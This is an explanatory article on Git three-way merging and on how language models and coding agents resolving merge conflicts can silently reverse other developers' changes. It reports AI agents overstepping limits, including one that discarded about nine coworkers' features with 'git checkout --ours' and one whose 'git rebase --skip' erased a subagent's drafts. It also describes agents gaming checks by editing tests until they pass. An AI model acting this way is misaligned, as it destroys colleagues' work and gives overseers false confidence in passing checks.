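# Regressions from merge conflicts resolved by language models, and the oversight of automated merging

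## How version control merges code and why conflicts arise

Version control software keeps the history of source code and lets many people change it at the same time. In Git, the system that most software projects now use, a developer records each set of changes as a commit and usually works on a branch, a line of commits separate from the shared main branch. A merge combines the changes from two branches. Git completes most merges automatically, but when the two branches contain different changes to the same piece of code, it stops and reports a merge conflict, which must be resolved before the merge can finish.

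Until recently, a developer decided how to resolve a merge conflict. Language models now often do this, many of them running as coding agents, which can read files, run commands, edit code and commit it. A wrong decision can cause a regression, a fault in something that used to work. The hardest kind to notice is a silent reversal, in which the merged code builds and passes its tests but has lost a fix that someone had already merged. What Git compares during a merge and how little of the history a conflict displays help explain how this can happen.

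### Three-way merging

A merge takes three versions of each file. The base is the last version that the two lines of work had in common. The main side is the current version on the shared main branch, and the branch side is the version on the branch being merged into it. *Merging with diff3* (jcoglan, 2017) explains that each Git commit stores a complete snapshot of the content rather than a list of changes, so Git has to compare each side with the base to work out what changed.

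The method comes from a Unix program called diff3. In 2007 Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, gave an exact description of it. The program compares the base with the main side and finds the largest set of lines that the two share in the same order, then does the same for the base and the branch side. Base lines that have a partner in both comparisons are stable. Between the stable stretches lie the regions where at least one side changed something, and the program sorts these by comparing their three texts. With O for the base text of a region, A for the main side's and B for the branch side's, there are four cases:

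| Texts of the region | What happened | What Git writes |
|---|---|---|
| O = B, A differs | Only the main side changed it | The main side's text |
| O = A, B differs | Only the branch side changed it | The branch side's text |
| A = B, O differs | Both sides made the same change | The text they share |
| O, A and B all differ | The sides made different changes | A conflict |

Khanna and colleagues call two identical changes a false conflict, but Git's manual lists them among the regions that merge cleanly. A region where the common ancestor and both edited versions all differ is a hunk, and the text that someone puts in its place is the resolution. By default, Git does not attempt a resolution. Git's *Advanced Merging* describes the policy as recognising unambiguous merges and leaving the rest to the user.

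Merging compares lines of text without recognizing functions or variables, and the outcome depends on how the lines are paired. Edits to distant parts of a file can therefore conflict, though programmers tend to assume they never do. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a file that repeats the same two lines, where one side adds another copy of the pair at the top and the other side replaces the last pair. The comparison can match the shifted copies to the wrong originals, causing a conflict however long the file is. They also proved that if one side edits only the start of a file and the other only the end, the merge is free of conflict provided that the unedited stretch between them contains a line that occurs exactly once in each of the three versions. A function header or a distinctive comment usually meets this condition.

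Another of their examples shows how resolving hunks one at a time can duplicate lines. The base has lines 1 to 6 in order. One side moves lines 4 and 5 ahead of 2, and the other moves line 3 to after 5. The program treats the first move partly as a clean insertion, so it places 4 and 5 near the top of the output. It then reports a conflict further down, where the second side's text also contains 4 and 5. Choosing that side's text leaves both lines in the file twice, and someone looking only at the hunk could not tell.

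### Conflict markers and the retry_delay example

Consider a program that waits before it tries again to reach a server. In the base, the delay after the nth failure is 2**n seconds (Python's notation for two to the power n):

```python
def retry_delay(n):
    return 2**n
```

After ten failures the wait is 1,024 seconds, about 17 minutes. A developer on the main side considers this too long and caps it with `min(2**n, 60)`. The same developer adds a test in a separate file to check that `retry_delay(10)` is at most 60. A developer on the branch side adds random jitter, `2**n + random()`, where `random()` gives a number between 0 and 1. Jitter is a common way to keep many clients that lost their connection at the same moment from all reconnecting at once. The new code also needs an import line at the top of the file.

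When someone merges the branch into main, the test comes in from the main side and the import from the branch side, both without comment, since only one side touched each. The return line differs in all three versions. Git writes both candidates into the file between markers:

```
from random import random

def retry_delay(n):
<<<<<<< HEAD
    return min(2**n, 60)
=======
    return 2**n + random()
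>>>>>>> jitter
```

`HEAD` is Git's name for the version the developer currently has checked out, here the main branch, and `jitter` is the name of the incoming branch. The base text is missing, which matters because different histories can produce the same markers. If the base had been `min(2**n, 300)`, for example, the main branch would have lowered an existing cap and `jitter` would have removed it, perhaps on purpose, but the file would look exactly as it does above.

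Git can print the base as well, in a format named after diff3:

```
def retry_delay(n):
<<<<<<< HEAD
    return min(2**n, 60)
||||||| base
    return 2**n
=======
    return 2**n + random()
>>>>>>> jitter
```

With the base text visible, it is clear that one side added a cap, the other added jitter, and neither removed anything. Developers have to turn on this format, called diff3. According to Git's configuration reference, the shorter style is the default and tends to produce smaller conflict regions, partly because it moves lines on which the two sides agree out of the conflict region. A newer style, zdiff3, also moves those lines out but keeps the base text. Whichever style is used, Git keeps all three versions of a conflicted file until the conflict is resolved, and a person or tool can retrieve the base with a command.

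There are at least two defensible resolutions:

```python
return min(2**n + random(), 60)    # cap the total
return min(2**n, 60) + random()    # add jitter after the cap
```

The two resolutions behave identically through the fifth failure, since 2**5 is only 32. From the sixth on, capping the total makes every wait exactly 60 seconds, which removes the jitter when an outage has lasted a while and many clients are waiting. Adding jitter after the cap keeps the clients spread out but lets the wait exceed the limit by up to a second. Only capping the total is sure to pass the main side's test. Adding jitter after the cap fails it on almost every run, because `random()` almost never returns zero.

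The first resolution is right if 60 seconds is a hard limit, for example because another system times out after a minute. But the developer may have just wanted a round number and would have accepted 61, in which case the second resolution with a looser test is better. Neither the conflict markers nor the base text records what either author intended. The commit messages may explain some of it, and `git log --merge` lists the commits on both sides that touched the conflicted file. The test is also evidence, but it is in a different file that merged cleanly, and the hunk does not refer to it. Someone who cannot tell which resolution is right can run `git merge --abort`, which cancels the merge and, if no uncommitted work interferes, restores the earlier state.

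### Merge commits, rebasing and squashing

Git can record the combined work in several ways. The simplest is a merge commit, a version with two parents, one from each side. The parents show which histories were merged, but the resulting text need not contain changes from both. For example, Git has a merge strategy, also called `ours`, that discards everything the other side did and still records a merge commit with both parents.

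Rebasing avoids the merge commit. Git sets the branch's commits aside and reapplies them one by one as new commits on top of the main branch, so the history forms a single line. It stops at each commit that conflicts, so a long branch can require several rounds of conflict resolution where a merge would require one.

Rebasing also swaps the meanings of "ours" and "theirs" in Git, as the manual page for `git rebase` warns. In a merge, "ours" is the branch the developer has checked out and "theirs" is the one coming in. A developer who merges main into the jitter branch therefore has the jitter as "ours" and the cap as "theirs". If the developer rebases the jitter branch onto main instead, Git starts from main, so "ours" is main plus any commits already replayed, and "theirs" is the developer's own work. Following an instruction to keep "ours" in every conflict would discard the cap in the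 merge and the jitter in the rebase.

Squashing combines a branch's changes into one ordinary commit on top of main. The content is the same as after a merge, but the new commit has a single parent and no link to the branch. If the developer keeps working on that branch, later merges still use the last common version from before the squash as their base. GitHub's *About pull request merges* warns that people who keep squashing from one long-running branch will have to resolve the same conflicts repeatedly. Squashing and rebasing both put any conflict resolution inside an ordinary commit, mixed with the author's own changes, so the history on main no longer shows that someone chose between two sides.

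### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Git reports the clash over the return line as a conflict because both sides edited the same region. This is a textual conflict. Two sides can also be incompatible without changing the same lines, in which case Git reports a clean merge.

Suppose the main side renames `retry_delay` to `backoff_delay` and updates every call to it, while the branch side adds a new file that calls `retry_delay`. The edits don't overlap, but the merged project calls a function that no longer exists. In a compiled language such as Java, the build fails, which is called a build conflict. In Python, which has no separate compilation step to catch the missing name, the error appears when the program loads the new file or first reaches the call.

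A semantic conflict also gets past the build. Suppose the main side caps the delay at 60 seconds, as before, and the branch side adds a loop in another file that retries until `retry_delay(n)` exceeds 3,600 and then gives up. This works with the base version, where the loop ends at the twelfth failure because 2**12 is 4,096. In the merged code, the delay never exceeds 60, so the program never gives up. Each developer's code was correct when written and passed that developer's tests.

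The categories can also overlap in a single merge. Someone may resolve a textual conflict with code that compiles but behaves in a way one side did not want, as happens when jitter is added after the cap and 60 was a strict limit. Merge tools that predate language models offer little protection against this. According to *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026), a collection of 7,938 conflicting hunks from public projects, such tools rely on rules about syntax and structure and struggle when a merge requires understanding what the code is meant to do. This limitation is the reason for trying language models on the task.

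### From pull request to main branch

On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting Git projects, a branch normally reaches main through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it (GitLab calls this a merge request). Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the proposed change. Colleagues read the changes, ask for corrections and approve them. A project can make these steps compulsory. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* describes rules that block a pull request if its checks fail or if it lacks a set number of approving reviews. However, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a result of "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies the rule just as "successful" does, so a compulsory check can be satisfied without having run.

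If main has since changed in a way that conflicts with the branch, the author typically brings the new main into the branch, resolves the conflicting hunks there and pushes the result. CI runs again on the combined code, and colleagues now have both the author's change and how the author combined it with other people's work to review in the pull request.

A textual conflict forces this step, but build and semantic conflicts do not. Whether CI can expose the latter two depends partly on GitHub's setting for required checks, which is "strict" if a branch must be up to date with main before it can merge and "loose" otherwise. Under loose checks, the loop that waits for a delay of more than an hour could have passed CI the day before the cap reached main, then merged afterward based on that earlier result.

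Approvals can go out of date in the same way, so a project can have GitHub dismiss them whenever someone pushes new commits to the pull request. This setting also dismisses approvals if the merge base (the last common version) brings in new changes after the review. With the setting on, GitHub also rejects a merge commit that a developer has made by hand and pushed directly to the protected branch, unless its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub generated. Developers must therefore submit hand-written resolutions through the pull request.

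Once a pull request has the required checks and approvals, someone presses the merge button, and the changes enter main as a merge commit, a squashed commit or a series of rebased commits. On GitHub, a project can offer several of these methods or enforce one. If it uses a merge queue, which tests approved pull requests in combination before they enter main, contributors can't choose the method. After the merge, every other open branch has to merge with the updated version of main.

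## What counts as a silently reversed change

A merge combines the changes made on the main side and the branch side since their common base. A change from either side is silently reversed when the merged code lacks its effect, nobody chose to drop it, and no error reveals the loss. The reversal can affect everything one side did or only a single line.

Suppose whoever resolves the `retry_delay` conflict keeps the branch's line, `return 2**n + random()`. After ten failures, the merged program waits between 1,024 and 1,025 seconds. The jitter works, but the 17-minute wait that the main-side developer had removed is back. Here the main side's test fails and reveals this, but if the developer had capped the delay without writing a test, no test would have failed.

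The definition refers to effects because checking only for a change's text can give the wrong answer. For example, the resolution `min(2**n + random(), 60)` doesn't contain the main side's expression, `min(2**n, 60)`, but it still keeps every wait within 60 seconds.

### Choosing a side and losing a change

It is harder to tell whether anyone chose to drop a change, because developers often discard one side on purpose. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers resolved a large fraction of real textual conflicts by taking one branch's version in full. A one-sided resolution is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

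The merged code may not show whether a change was dropped on purpose. Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, examined a merge in MPAndroidChart, a charting library. Each side had loosened the same condition differently, and the merge kept one side's version and dropped part of the other's change. An oversight could have produced this code, but Sousa and colleagues note that a developer may also discard another developer's changes intentionally in such a merge.

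Amirkhani (2026), in *Notes on Agentic Engineering*, describes a merge that combined intended and unintended reversals. A long-lived branch had 14 commits, some of them meant to undo an architectural change, while main had gained 356 commits. A coding agent, told to take the simplest option, merged main into the branch and resolved all five conflicts with `git checkout --ours`, reasoning that the branch represented the state Amirkhani wanted. That was true of the architecture, but the command also discarded work in the same files on roughly nine features by five coworkers, which had reached main after the branch split off. Git reported a clean state, and Amirkhani noticed the problem just before the agent was due to ask for a push.

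The command replaces the whole conflicted file with the branch's version, including the parts that Git had merged without conflict. The similarly named merge option `-X ours` resolves only the conflicting hunks in favour of one side and, according to Git's manual, still brings in the other side's remaining changes.

The agent chose a side without looking at what the coworkers had added, and nobody had decided to remove their features. Choosing a side counts as deciding to drop a change only if whoever chooses knows the change is there. By that standard, undoing the architecture was deliberate, but losing the coworkers' features would have been a silent reversal.

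### Similar faults

A change can disappear because the other side made it unnecessary. If the branch side deletes `retry_delay` and leaves retrying to a library, the main side's cap has nothing left to apply to. Coding agents often create conflicts of this general kind. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) replayed merges between pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open in the same project at the same time. In 26.8 percent of the conflicts, one pull request had edited a file that the other had deleted. For `retry_delay`, accepting the deletion does no harm if the library keeps its waits short. If the library also waits 17 minutes after ten failures, the cap was still needed and the old problem returns.

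In a semantic conflict, such as the retry loop that never gives up once the delay has a cap, both edits are present but interfere with each other. The branch side's intended behaviour is missing, as in a reversal, but the merged program still runs the changed code or a substitute for it. Capping the total in `retry_delay` is also a semantic conflict, since the program still computes the jitter that the cap hides. A developer can undo a reversal by restoring the lost change, but fixing a semantic conflict requires new code.

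A merge may also contain code found on neither side. Git users call this an evil merge, and *fun with recreating evil merge* (2015) shows why one can be necessary. One side renames a function `F` to `newF`, and the other adds calls to `F`. The merge has to change those calls to `newF`, which creates lines that neither side had. Both defensible resolutions of `retry_delay` are evil merges. The new code can be wrong, but that is a separate fault from losing a change. Git's manual discourages adding substantial changes to a merge commit but accepts small fixes such as a new version number.

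A silently reversed change normally remains in the history of the side that made it. Losing uncommitted work is a different problem, because that work is in neither side's history and `git merge --abort` cannot always restore it.

### Hard cases

Two developers can fix the same fault in different ways. In an example from Sousa and colleagues, the base sets `y` to 1 if `x` is greater than 0 and to 0 otherwise, which is the wrong way round. One developer swaps the two results, and the other changes the test to `x <= 0`. Both fixed programs behave identically, so a merge that takes either one loses nothing, even though the other developer's edit is missing. Keeping both edits would be a mistake because they cancel out. The result is strictly a semantic conflict, since both edits still run, but users get the original fault back.

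The person or model resolving a conflict can also rewrite a fix. Suppose the resolution of `retry_delay` is `2**min(n, 5) + random()`, which waits between 32 and 33 seconds after ten failures and passes the main side's test. The fix has survived if the cap was meant to keep waits under a minute, but not if the server's operators wanted clients to wait a full minute during a long outage.

A moved function is easier to classify, though the loss is easy to miss. Suppose the main side moves `retry_delay` from `network.py` to `backoff.py`, while the branch side adds jitter to it in `network.py`. Git can detect a renamed file, but it doesn't track a single function moved between existing files, so it reports a conflict in `network.py` between a deletion and an edit. Accepting the deletion looks right because the function is now in another file, but the copy in `backoff.py` has no jitter. Keeping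 the edited function in `network.py` as well preserves the jitter in the repository, but the program never runs it if the rest of the code calls the copy in `backoff.py`. Both outcomes are silent reversals if nobody notices them, and restoring the jitter means making the edit again in `backoff.py`.

The hardest case to judge is a fix that disappears together with its test. For example, the main side adds a cap and a test for it. Someone resolves the conflict by keeping the branch's line, sees the test fail, and deletes it as out of date. The merged project is consistent and its remaining tests pass. Deliberately removing the cap would leave exactly the same code, because developers normally remove a feature's tests along with it. A commit message or pull request comment may show that someone meant to remove the cap, but the deleted test doesn't, since a person or agent might delete it just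 to complete the merge. If nobody decided to abandon the cap, the merge has lost two main-side changes, the cap and its test.

The definition misses some reversals because it compares the base only with the final state of each side. Suppose both sides add the cap after they diverge, and the branch side later removes it because it causes trouble. The branch's text now matches the base, so Git finds a change only on the main side and puts the cap into the merged code. Git's manual describes this behaviour and says that some people find it confusing. Microsoft (2018), in a developer blog post, describes the same problem with a change copied from one branch to another, and notes that there may be no merge conflict to warn developers. The merge has overridden a developer's decision to remove the cap, but the definition doesn't count it because the branch side doesn't differ from the base. Only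 the branch's individual commits show the removal.

### The formal condition

Sousa and colleagues give an exact condition for a merge free of semantic conflict. It concerns four programs that start from the same state *s*: the base O, the main side A, the branch side B and the merged program M. If O_i(s) is the *i*th value that the base outputs, and likewise for the others, the following must hold for every *s* and every *i*:

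```
if O_i(s) ≠ A_i(s), then M_i(s) = A_i(s)
if O_i(s) ≠ B_i(s), then M_i(s) = B_i(s)
otherwise, O_i(s) = A_i(s) = B_i(s) = M_i(s)
```

Wherever one side changed what the program outputs, the merged program must produce that side's output. Where neither side changed the output, the merged program must behave like the base. Outputs include return values and any other effects the programmer considers relevant, such as writing to a screen.

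The condition compares values because comparing text gives wrong answers. Sousa and colleagues illustrate this with two developers who fix the same bug by adding 1 to `x` in different places. If `x` starts at 0, the base outputs 0 and each side outputs 1, but a textual merge includes both additions and outputs 2. A rule about text accepts this merge because it contains both edits, while the condition on values rejects it because the output should be 1. They based the example on Apple's "goto fail" security bug, a duplicated statement that many people suspect came from a faulty merge.

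Applying the condition to `retry_delay` shows how strict it is. Let *r* be the random number, greater than 0 and less than 1, and assume that every version draws the same one:

| Version | Wait after 5 failures | Wait after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 1,024 |
| Main side | 32 | 60 |
| Branch side | 32 + r | 1,024 + r |
| Merge that keeps the branch's line | 32 + r | 1,024 + r |
| Merge that caps the total | 32 + r | 60 |
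| Merge that adds jitter after the cap | 32 + r | 60 + r |

After five failures, all three merges satisfy the condition. After ten, the merged program would have to wait both 60 seconds and 1,024 + r seconds, so no resolution can satisfy the condition. The merge that loses the cap differs from the main side, and the merge that caps the total differs from the branch side. Adding jitter after the cap matches neither side, although it may be the best of the three. The condition correctly shows that the two sides are incompatible at this point, but it cannot distinguish a reversal from a reasonable compromise.

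It also does not depend on whether anyone chose to drop a change. Sousa and colleagues used their tool, SafeMerge, to check 52 merges from nine Java projects. In 14 of them, textual merging had reported a conflict, which a developer had probably resolved by hand. Eight of those 14 violated the condition, but the researchers caution that these are not necessarily bugs.

The condition covers only runs in which all four programs finish, so it doesn't apply to a merged retry loop that never ends. It also doesn't cover concurrent programs, in which several parts run at the same time. SafeMerge, in addition, doesn't handle exceptions or renamed methods, and its results hold only if the code that the checked method calls in other classes hasn't changed. A merge can lose a test or a page of documentation and still satisfy the condition, because such a loss usually doesn't change the program's output.

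### Why merging again does not restore the change

Someone who notices that a change is missing may try to merge the same branch again, but this won't restore it. Suppose a developer merged `jitter` into main and kept only main's line. The merge commit makes every commit on `jitter` part of main's history, so running `git merge jitter` again only prints "Already up to date." Git checks whether the commits are in the history, not whether their changes are still in the files.

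Adding a new commit to the branch before merging again doesn't restore the lost change. The base for the next merge is the old tip of `jitter`, where the return line is `2**n + random()`. The branch still has that line, so Git finds a change only on main, keeps `min(2**n, 60)` and reports no conflict.

A loss can spread to other branches in the same way. If a colleague starts a branch while main has the cap, and a bad merge then removes the cap from main, the colleague's branch will lose the cap the next time they merge main into it, unless they have also edited that line.

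*How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) describes the same mechanism after a deliberate revert. A team merged a branch, reverted the merge because it broke something, fixed the branch and merged it again, but main received only the changes made after the revert. Torvalds explains that reverting a merge undoes its effect on the files but keeps the merge in the history, so Git still treats it as the last shared state in later merges. A resolution that drops one side's change leaves the repository in much the same position, but without a revert commit to show that something is missing. To get the change back, someone has to make it again in a new commit.

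Squashing leaves no such link between the histories. If someone squashes `jitter` into main and loses the jitter, merging the branch again brings back the conflict, giving them another chance to resolve it correctly.

People caused this kind of loss before language models resolved conflicts. Atlassian's *Pull Request is automatically marked merged in Bitbucket Data Center*, a support article for its code-hosting product, describes a pull request from a feature branch to main with a conflict in one file. Protection rules can prevent a user from resolving a conflict on the feature branch. In the example, the user creates a new branch from main and merges the feature branch into it. While resolving the conflict, the user unstages the files that had merged cleanly, so Git commits only the conflicted one. The user then opens a second pull request and merges the new branch into main.

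Main now has the feature's full history but only part of its code. Bitbucket automatically marks the original pull request as merged, because main's history contains all of that request's commits. The missing code comes entirely from files that had no conflict, so someone who checked only the resolved hunk would find nothing wrong. Merging the feature branch again shows no differences. Atlassian suggests that a team that notices immediately copy the missing code by hand onto a new branch and merge that.

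## How language models resolve conflicts and lose changes

A language model resolving a merge conflict can discard someone's changes, just as a developer can. How this happens depends on how much of the project the tool shows the model, what kind of answer the model can give, and what the tool checks before accepting it. Merge tools based on machine learning differ widely in all three.

### From choosing lines to writing them

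The early tools could only choose from existing text. DeepMerge, as Schesch and Ernst describe it, takes each line of a resolution from one of the two sides. For `retry_delay`, it could keep the cap, the jitter or both lines, but it couldn't produce either of the defensible resolutions, because they combine the two sides within a single line. Keeping both lines would give this:

```python
def retry_delay(n):
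    return min(2**n, 60)
    return 2**n + random()
```

The function ends at the first `return`, so the jitter is in the file but never runs.

MergeBERT (2022) treats merging as a classification problem. A neural network assigns each conflict to one of nine patterns, such as taking the left side, the right side or the base, or joining the two sides. This limits the tool to existing text, but large studies have found that the vast majority of conflicts don't require developers to write new code, according to *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026).

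MergeGen (2023) removed the limit by generating the resolution as new text, and it performed slightly better than MergeBERT. It still required training a model for the task. Gmerge instead prompted GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, with several examples of resolved conflicts.

Newer models can work from instructions alone. In their prompt for Merge-Bench, Schesch and Ernst ask the model to consider what both sides are trying to achieve, and to return the conflict unchanged if the intent is ambiguous. They also used this prompt to train LLMergeJ, a model for Java conflicts, by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. An exact match with the developers' text earned 1 point, the same code with different comments or spacing earned 0.5, leaving the conflict in place earned 0.1, and anything else earned nothing. With these rewards, abstaining can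 earn more on average than guessing only if the chance of an exact match is below 10 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, guessing earns at least twice as much on average as abstaining.

A model that generates text can write `min(2**n + random(), 60)`, but it can also return code that is malformed, incomplete or unrelated to either side, so a tool that uses one needs to check its output.

### ConflictAgent's solver loop

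ConflictAgent, the software behind *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (July 2026), surrounds a general-purpose model with automatic checks. It resolves one hunk of a Java file at a time:

1. It runs Git's `merge-file` command on the base and the two sides to rebuild the conflicted file in diff3 format.
2. It locates the hunk to resolve, since a file can contain several.
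3. It builds a prompt containing a window onto the file. The window includes the import lines, an outline of the surrounding types, and the smallest complete block of code that encloses the hunk. If the file is small, the prompt contains all of it.
4. It asks the model to replace only the marked hunk, and to state its strategy and confidence.
5. It splices the answer into the full file.
6. It checks that no conflict markers remain, that the file parses as Java, and that it contains no duplicate declarations.
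7. If a check fails, it sends the error to the model and tries again, up to four times. If the output still fails, it abstains.

Splicing protects the rest of the file because the model's output can only replace the hunk. The check for duplicate declarations catches output that includes too much, such as a method that already appears below the hunk.

None of the checks compares the result with what each side changed. In a Java version of `retry_delay`, keeping the branch's line would pass all three checks on the first attempt, so the loop would end with the cap missing. The syntax check doesn't compile the code, so it would accept a call to a method that no longer exists. If a file still contains markers from other conflicts, ConflictAgent can't parse it and checks only for markers.

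The loop abstains when the model's output is malformed, but a well-formed answer may be just as doubtful. The study also tested a prompt that lets the model decline a conflict. Both models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, declined a conflict from the Matisse project, and a human had also labeled its two sides incompatible. However, the study's main results, including a match with the developers' decision in about 55 percent of such conflicts, come from a prompt that requires an answer.

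### What coding agents can do

ConflictAgent's model receives only what the tool puts in the prompt. For `retry_delay`, the prompt would include the import of `random` but not the test in another file or the commit messages. A coding agent can look for the test and messages itself, edit other files and run the tests. *GitGoodBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use Git, gives an agent a set of conflicts and requires it to reproduce the developers' merge commit.

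Companies already sell conflict resolution by language models as a feature. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests* (2026) describes how a developer can ask the Copilot coding agent, in a comment, to merge main into a pull request and resolve the conflicts. Copilot works in its own cloud environment, checks that the build and tests still pass, and pushes the result. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, says its agent reads both branches to work out why each side made its changes, and edits code outside the conflicting hunks if necessary. The agent then checks for leftover conflict markers, runs the project's build and linter (a program that flags suspicious code), and creates a merge commit.

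Willison (2026), in *Changes to Using Git with coding agents*, writes that agents can handle even the most complicated conflicts by reasoning about the intent of the new code, and can make sure that any automated tests pass before completing the merge. Neither his account nor the companies' descriptions measure how often agents resolve conflicts correctly.

Running the tests would help with `retry_delay`, but relying on tests favours whichever side has them. Suppose an agent first adds jitter after the cap. The main side's test, which isn't in the conflict hunk, fails, so the agent caps the total and pushes the result once the test passes. The branch side has no test for the jitter, so nothing fails when the cap cancels it.

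An agent can also make repairs that ConflictAgent can't, such as updating a call in another file that still uses a function's old name. The same freedom lets it damage code that Git had already merged correctly.

There are seven likely ways for a change to get lost. Some have documented cases, while others are inferences from how Git and coding tools work:

| How the change gets lost | Evidence |
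|---|---|
| The model sees the hunk but not the commits behind it | Documented in a user report, without code |
| The model or agent keeps one side whole | Documented in a case caught before the push |
| The model confuses "ours" and "theirs" in a rebase | Inferred |
| An agent rewrites a file from an outdated copy | Inferred for merges; users have reported similar losses in an editor |
| The tool replaces a hunk with nothing | Documented in a user report, with public commits |
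| An agent edits the tests until they pass | Inferred for merges; documented in automatic program repair |
| Git replays a stored wrong resolution | Inferred |

### Missing the history and the wider code

A model that sees only the conflicting text has to guess why the two sides differ. *Resolving merge / rebase conflicts seems incorrect*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes this problem in a July 2025 version of the editor. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got the resolution wrong in the same way. They appeared to have looked only at the conflict, not at the commits that caused it. When the user complained, the models tried to search the whole repository's log, which the user said would never work in a very large repository. After the user told them to read the logs of the affected files, they produced a resolution that needed only a small correction.

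The post includes no code or commits, so readers can't check whether the first attempts lost a change or merely combined the two sides badly. It also doesn't prove that the history made the difference, because the user had told the models that their first answer was wrong, and that alone may have helped.

Showing the model more of the surrounding file is another option, but the relevant code may be far away. *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel in which one version adds an `idmap` parameter to a function and uses it in a second change 99 lines away. Anyone who resolves a conflict over the parameter also has to reconsider the second change, even if Git merged it cleanly. Merge-Bench shows a model at most 20 lines on either side of a hunk, which wouldn't include the second change. A larger window wouldn't help if the related code were in another file.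 *Rover* also cites an earlier benchmark, ConGra, in which longer stretches of adjacent code didn't consistently improve results.

Their tool, Rover, uses program analysis to choose which code to put in the model's prompt. It builds a graph of the functions, types, variables and imports in the changed files of both versions, linking those that depend on each other, and then groups each conflict with the changes connected to it. With Rover, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored roughly 10 to 13 percent higher on three measures of similarity to the developers' resolutions than it did alone. These measures don't establish that a resolution is correct, since it can be very similar to the developers' version and still lack the line that contained a fix.

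Zhang and colleagues argue that letting an agent explore the repository is less reliable than using program analysis. The agent's search can vary from run to run and miss relevant code, and when a resolution is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the agent lacked information or reasoned badly. But program analysis has limits too. In the `retry_delay` example, it could link the function to the new test that calls it but couldn't show whether 60 seconds was a strict limit.

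### Keeping one side, or the wrong side

Keeping one side of a conflict whole is an easy way to pass automatic checks. Each side's code usually built and passed its own tests before the merge, but a combination of the two is new and may contain an error. A tool that retries until its checks pass could therefore reject a better combination that had a small error and then accept a one-sided resolution. This is an inference, and the case Amirkhani describes had a different cause. The agent in that case discarded five coworkers' changes because it had instructions to take the simplest option and assumed that the branch was the version to keep.

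Combining both sides can also be a mistake. In one conflict from mybatis-3, a Java project, the developer kept one side, but both of ConflictAgent's models wrote a plausible combination of the two. Combining can also reverse a change. If the branch side of `retry_delay` had deliberately removed an older cap, a resolution with both the cap and the jitter would look like a fair compromise but restore the cap.

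A model may also keep the wrong side because a rebase swaps "ours" and "theirs". Suppose a developer on the `jitter` branch asks a model to keep "my changes" wherever there is a conflict. A model that takes `HEAD` to mean the developer's own work would keep the developer's changes when merging main into the branch, but main's changes when rebasing the branch onto main.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, calls the two sides "current" and "incoming", but a rebase also swaps these labels. The VS Code documentation advises developers to inspect the changes "rather than choosing a side by name". The editor's experimental AI feature for resolving conflicts considers the base and the changes on each branch.

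Ordinary software has also mishandled this choice. Atlassian's *Resolving Conflicts using Mine/Theirs during rebase* describes a bug, since fixed, in the company's Git program Sourcetree that removed all the changes when a user chose either "mine" or "theirs" during a rebase.

### Outdated copies and shared files

When an agent reads a file, a copy of the text stays in its context, the material the model draws on when it writes. If someone else changes the file and the agent then rewrites the whole file from its copy, the other person's change is lost.

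Git protects against this while the agent stays on its own branch. The branch's files may be out of date, but the merge base is equally old, so Git doesn't treat missing updates as deletions when it merges the branch. This protection ends after a merge. Suppose an agent reads `network.py`, merges main and correctly resolves the conflict over `retry_delay`. It then tidies an unrelated function by rewriting the whole file from the text it read before the merge. This removes the cap, and Git records the removal as an ordinary edit.

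Cursor users have reported similar losses outside merges. A reply in the forum thread *Agent changes in non-opened file revert on file open* describes a known issue in which changes can revert if the same file is open in both the agent review tab and the regular editor. A reply in another thread, *Cursor randomly reverts code without consent... recurring*, says changes may revert to an earlier state when an agent is interrupted or stopped. The user in that thread noticed the problem while running several agents at once. The editor causes the first problem and may cause the second, so neither report shows that a model wrote back old text.

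Agents can also misjudge how their work will combine with someone else's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same code. Each agent worked in its own container, and the two could send each other messages. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. In some of the failures, an agent overwrote changes it believed would merge cleanly. The 25 percent figure reflects every kind of failure, including unclear messages and broken promises, so it doesn't measure how often agents overwrote each other's code.

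If two agents share a working directory, one can destroy text that Git has never stored. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes such a loss on 15 September 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had started a second agent (a subagent), which added 25 draft posts to a file that Git was tracking. While resolving a rebase conflict in the same directory, the main agent ran `git rebase --skip`, which drops the commit that caused the conflict and resets the tracked files. This erased all 25 drafts. The subagent's 26 media files survived because Git wasn't tracking them, and the team recovered the drafts from a copy that the subagent had left outside the repository.

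This was a loss of uncommitted working files rather than a silent reversal. The account is first-person, but rulestack includes commands that reproduce the loss without an agent, so the problem doesn't depend on Claude Code or its model. It can arise whenever one person or program edits a tracked file while another is resolving a conflict in the same directory.

### Hunks replaced with nothing

A model can also return an empty resolution. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* reports that generative tools struggle with large inputs and non-English text, which can result in truncated or empty output. In the evaluation of ConflictAgent, Gemini produced two empty resolutions that the study could not grade.

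Whether a check catches the problem depends on the file type. If a tool deletes the only line inside `retry_delay` in Python, the file has a syntax error because a function must have a body. In Java, the same deletion leaves an empty method, which parses and could pass all of ConflictAgent's checks, although it wouldn't compile. In a text document, deleting a paragraph usually causes no error.

A user reported such a loss in 2026 with version 2.3.1 of Antigravity, Google's development software for coding agents. An agent had written and reviewed an update to a Markdown design document. When Antigravity merged the latest changes from main into the update's branch, its merge commit replaced several conflicting regions with blank lines. This removed about 125 meaningful lines, including most of a table, several definitions, the accessibility requirements and a set of design decisions.

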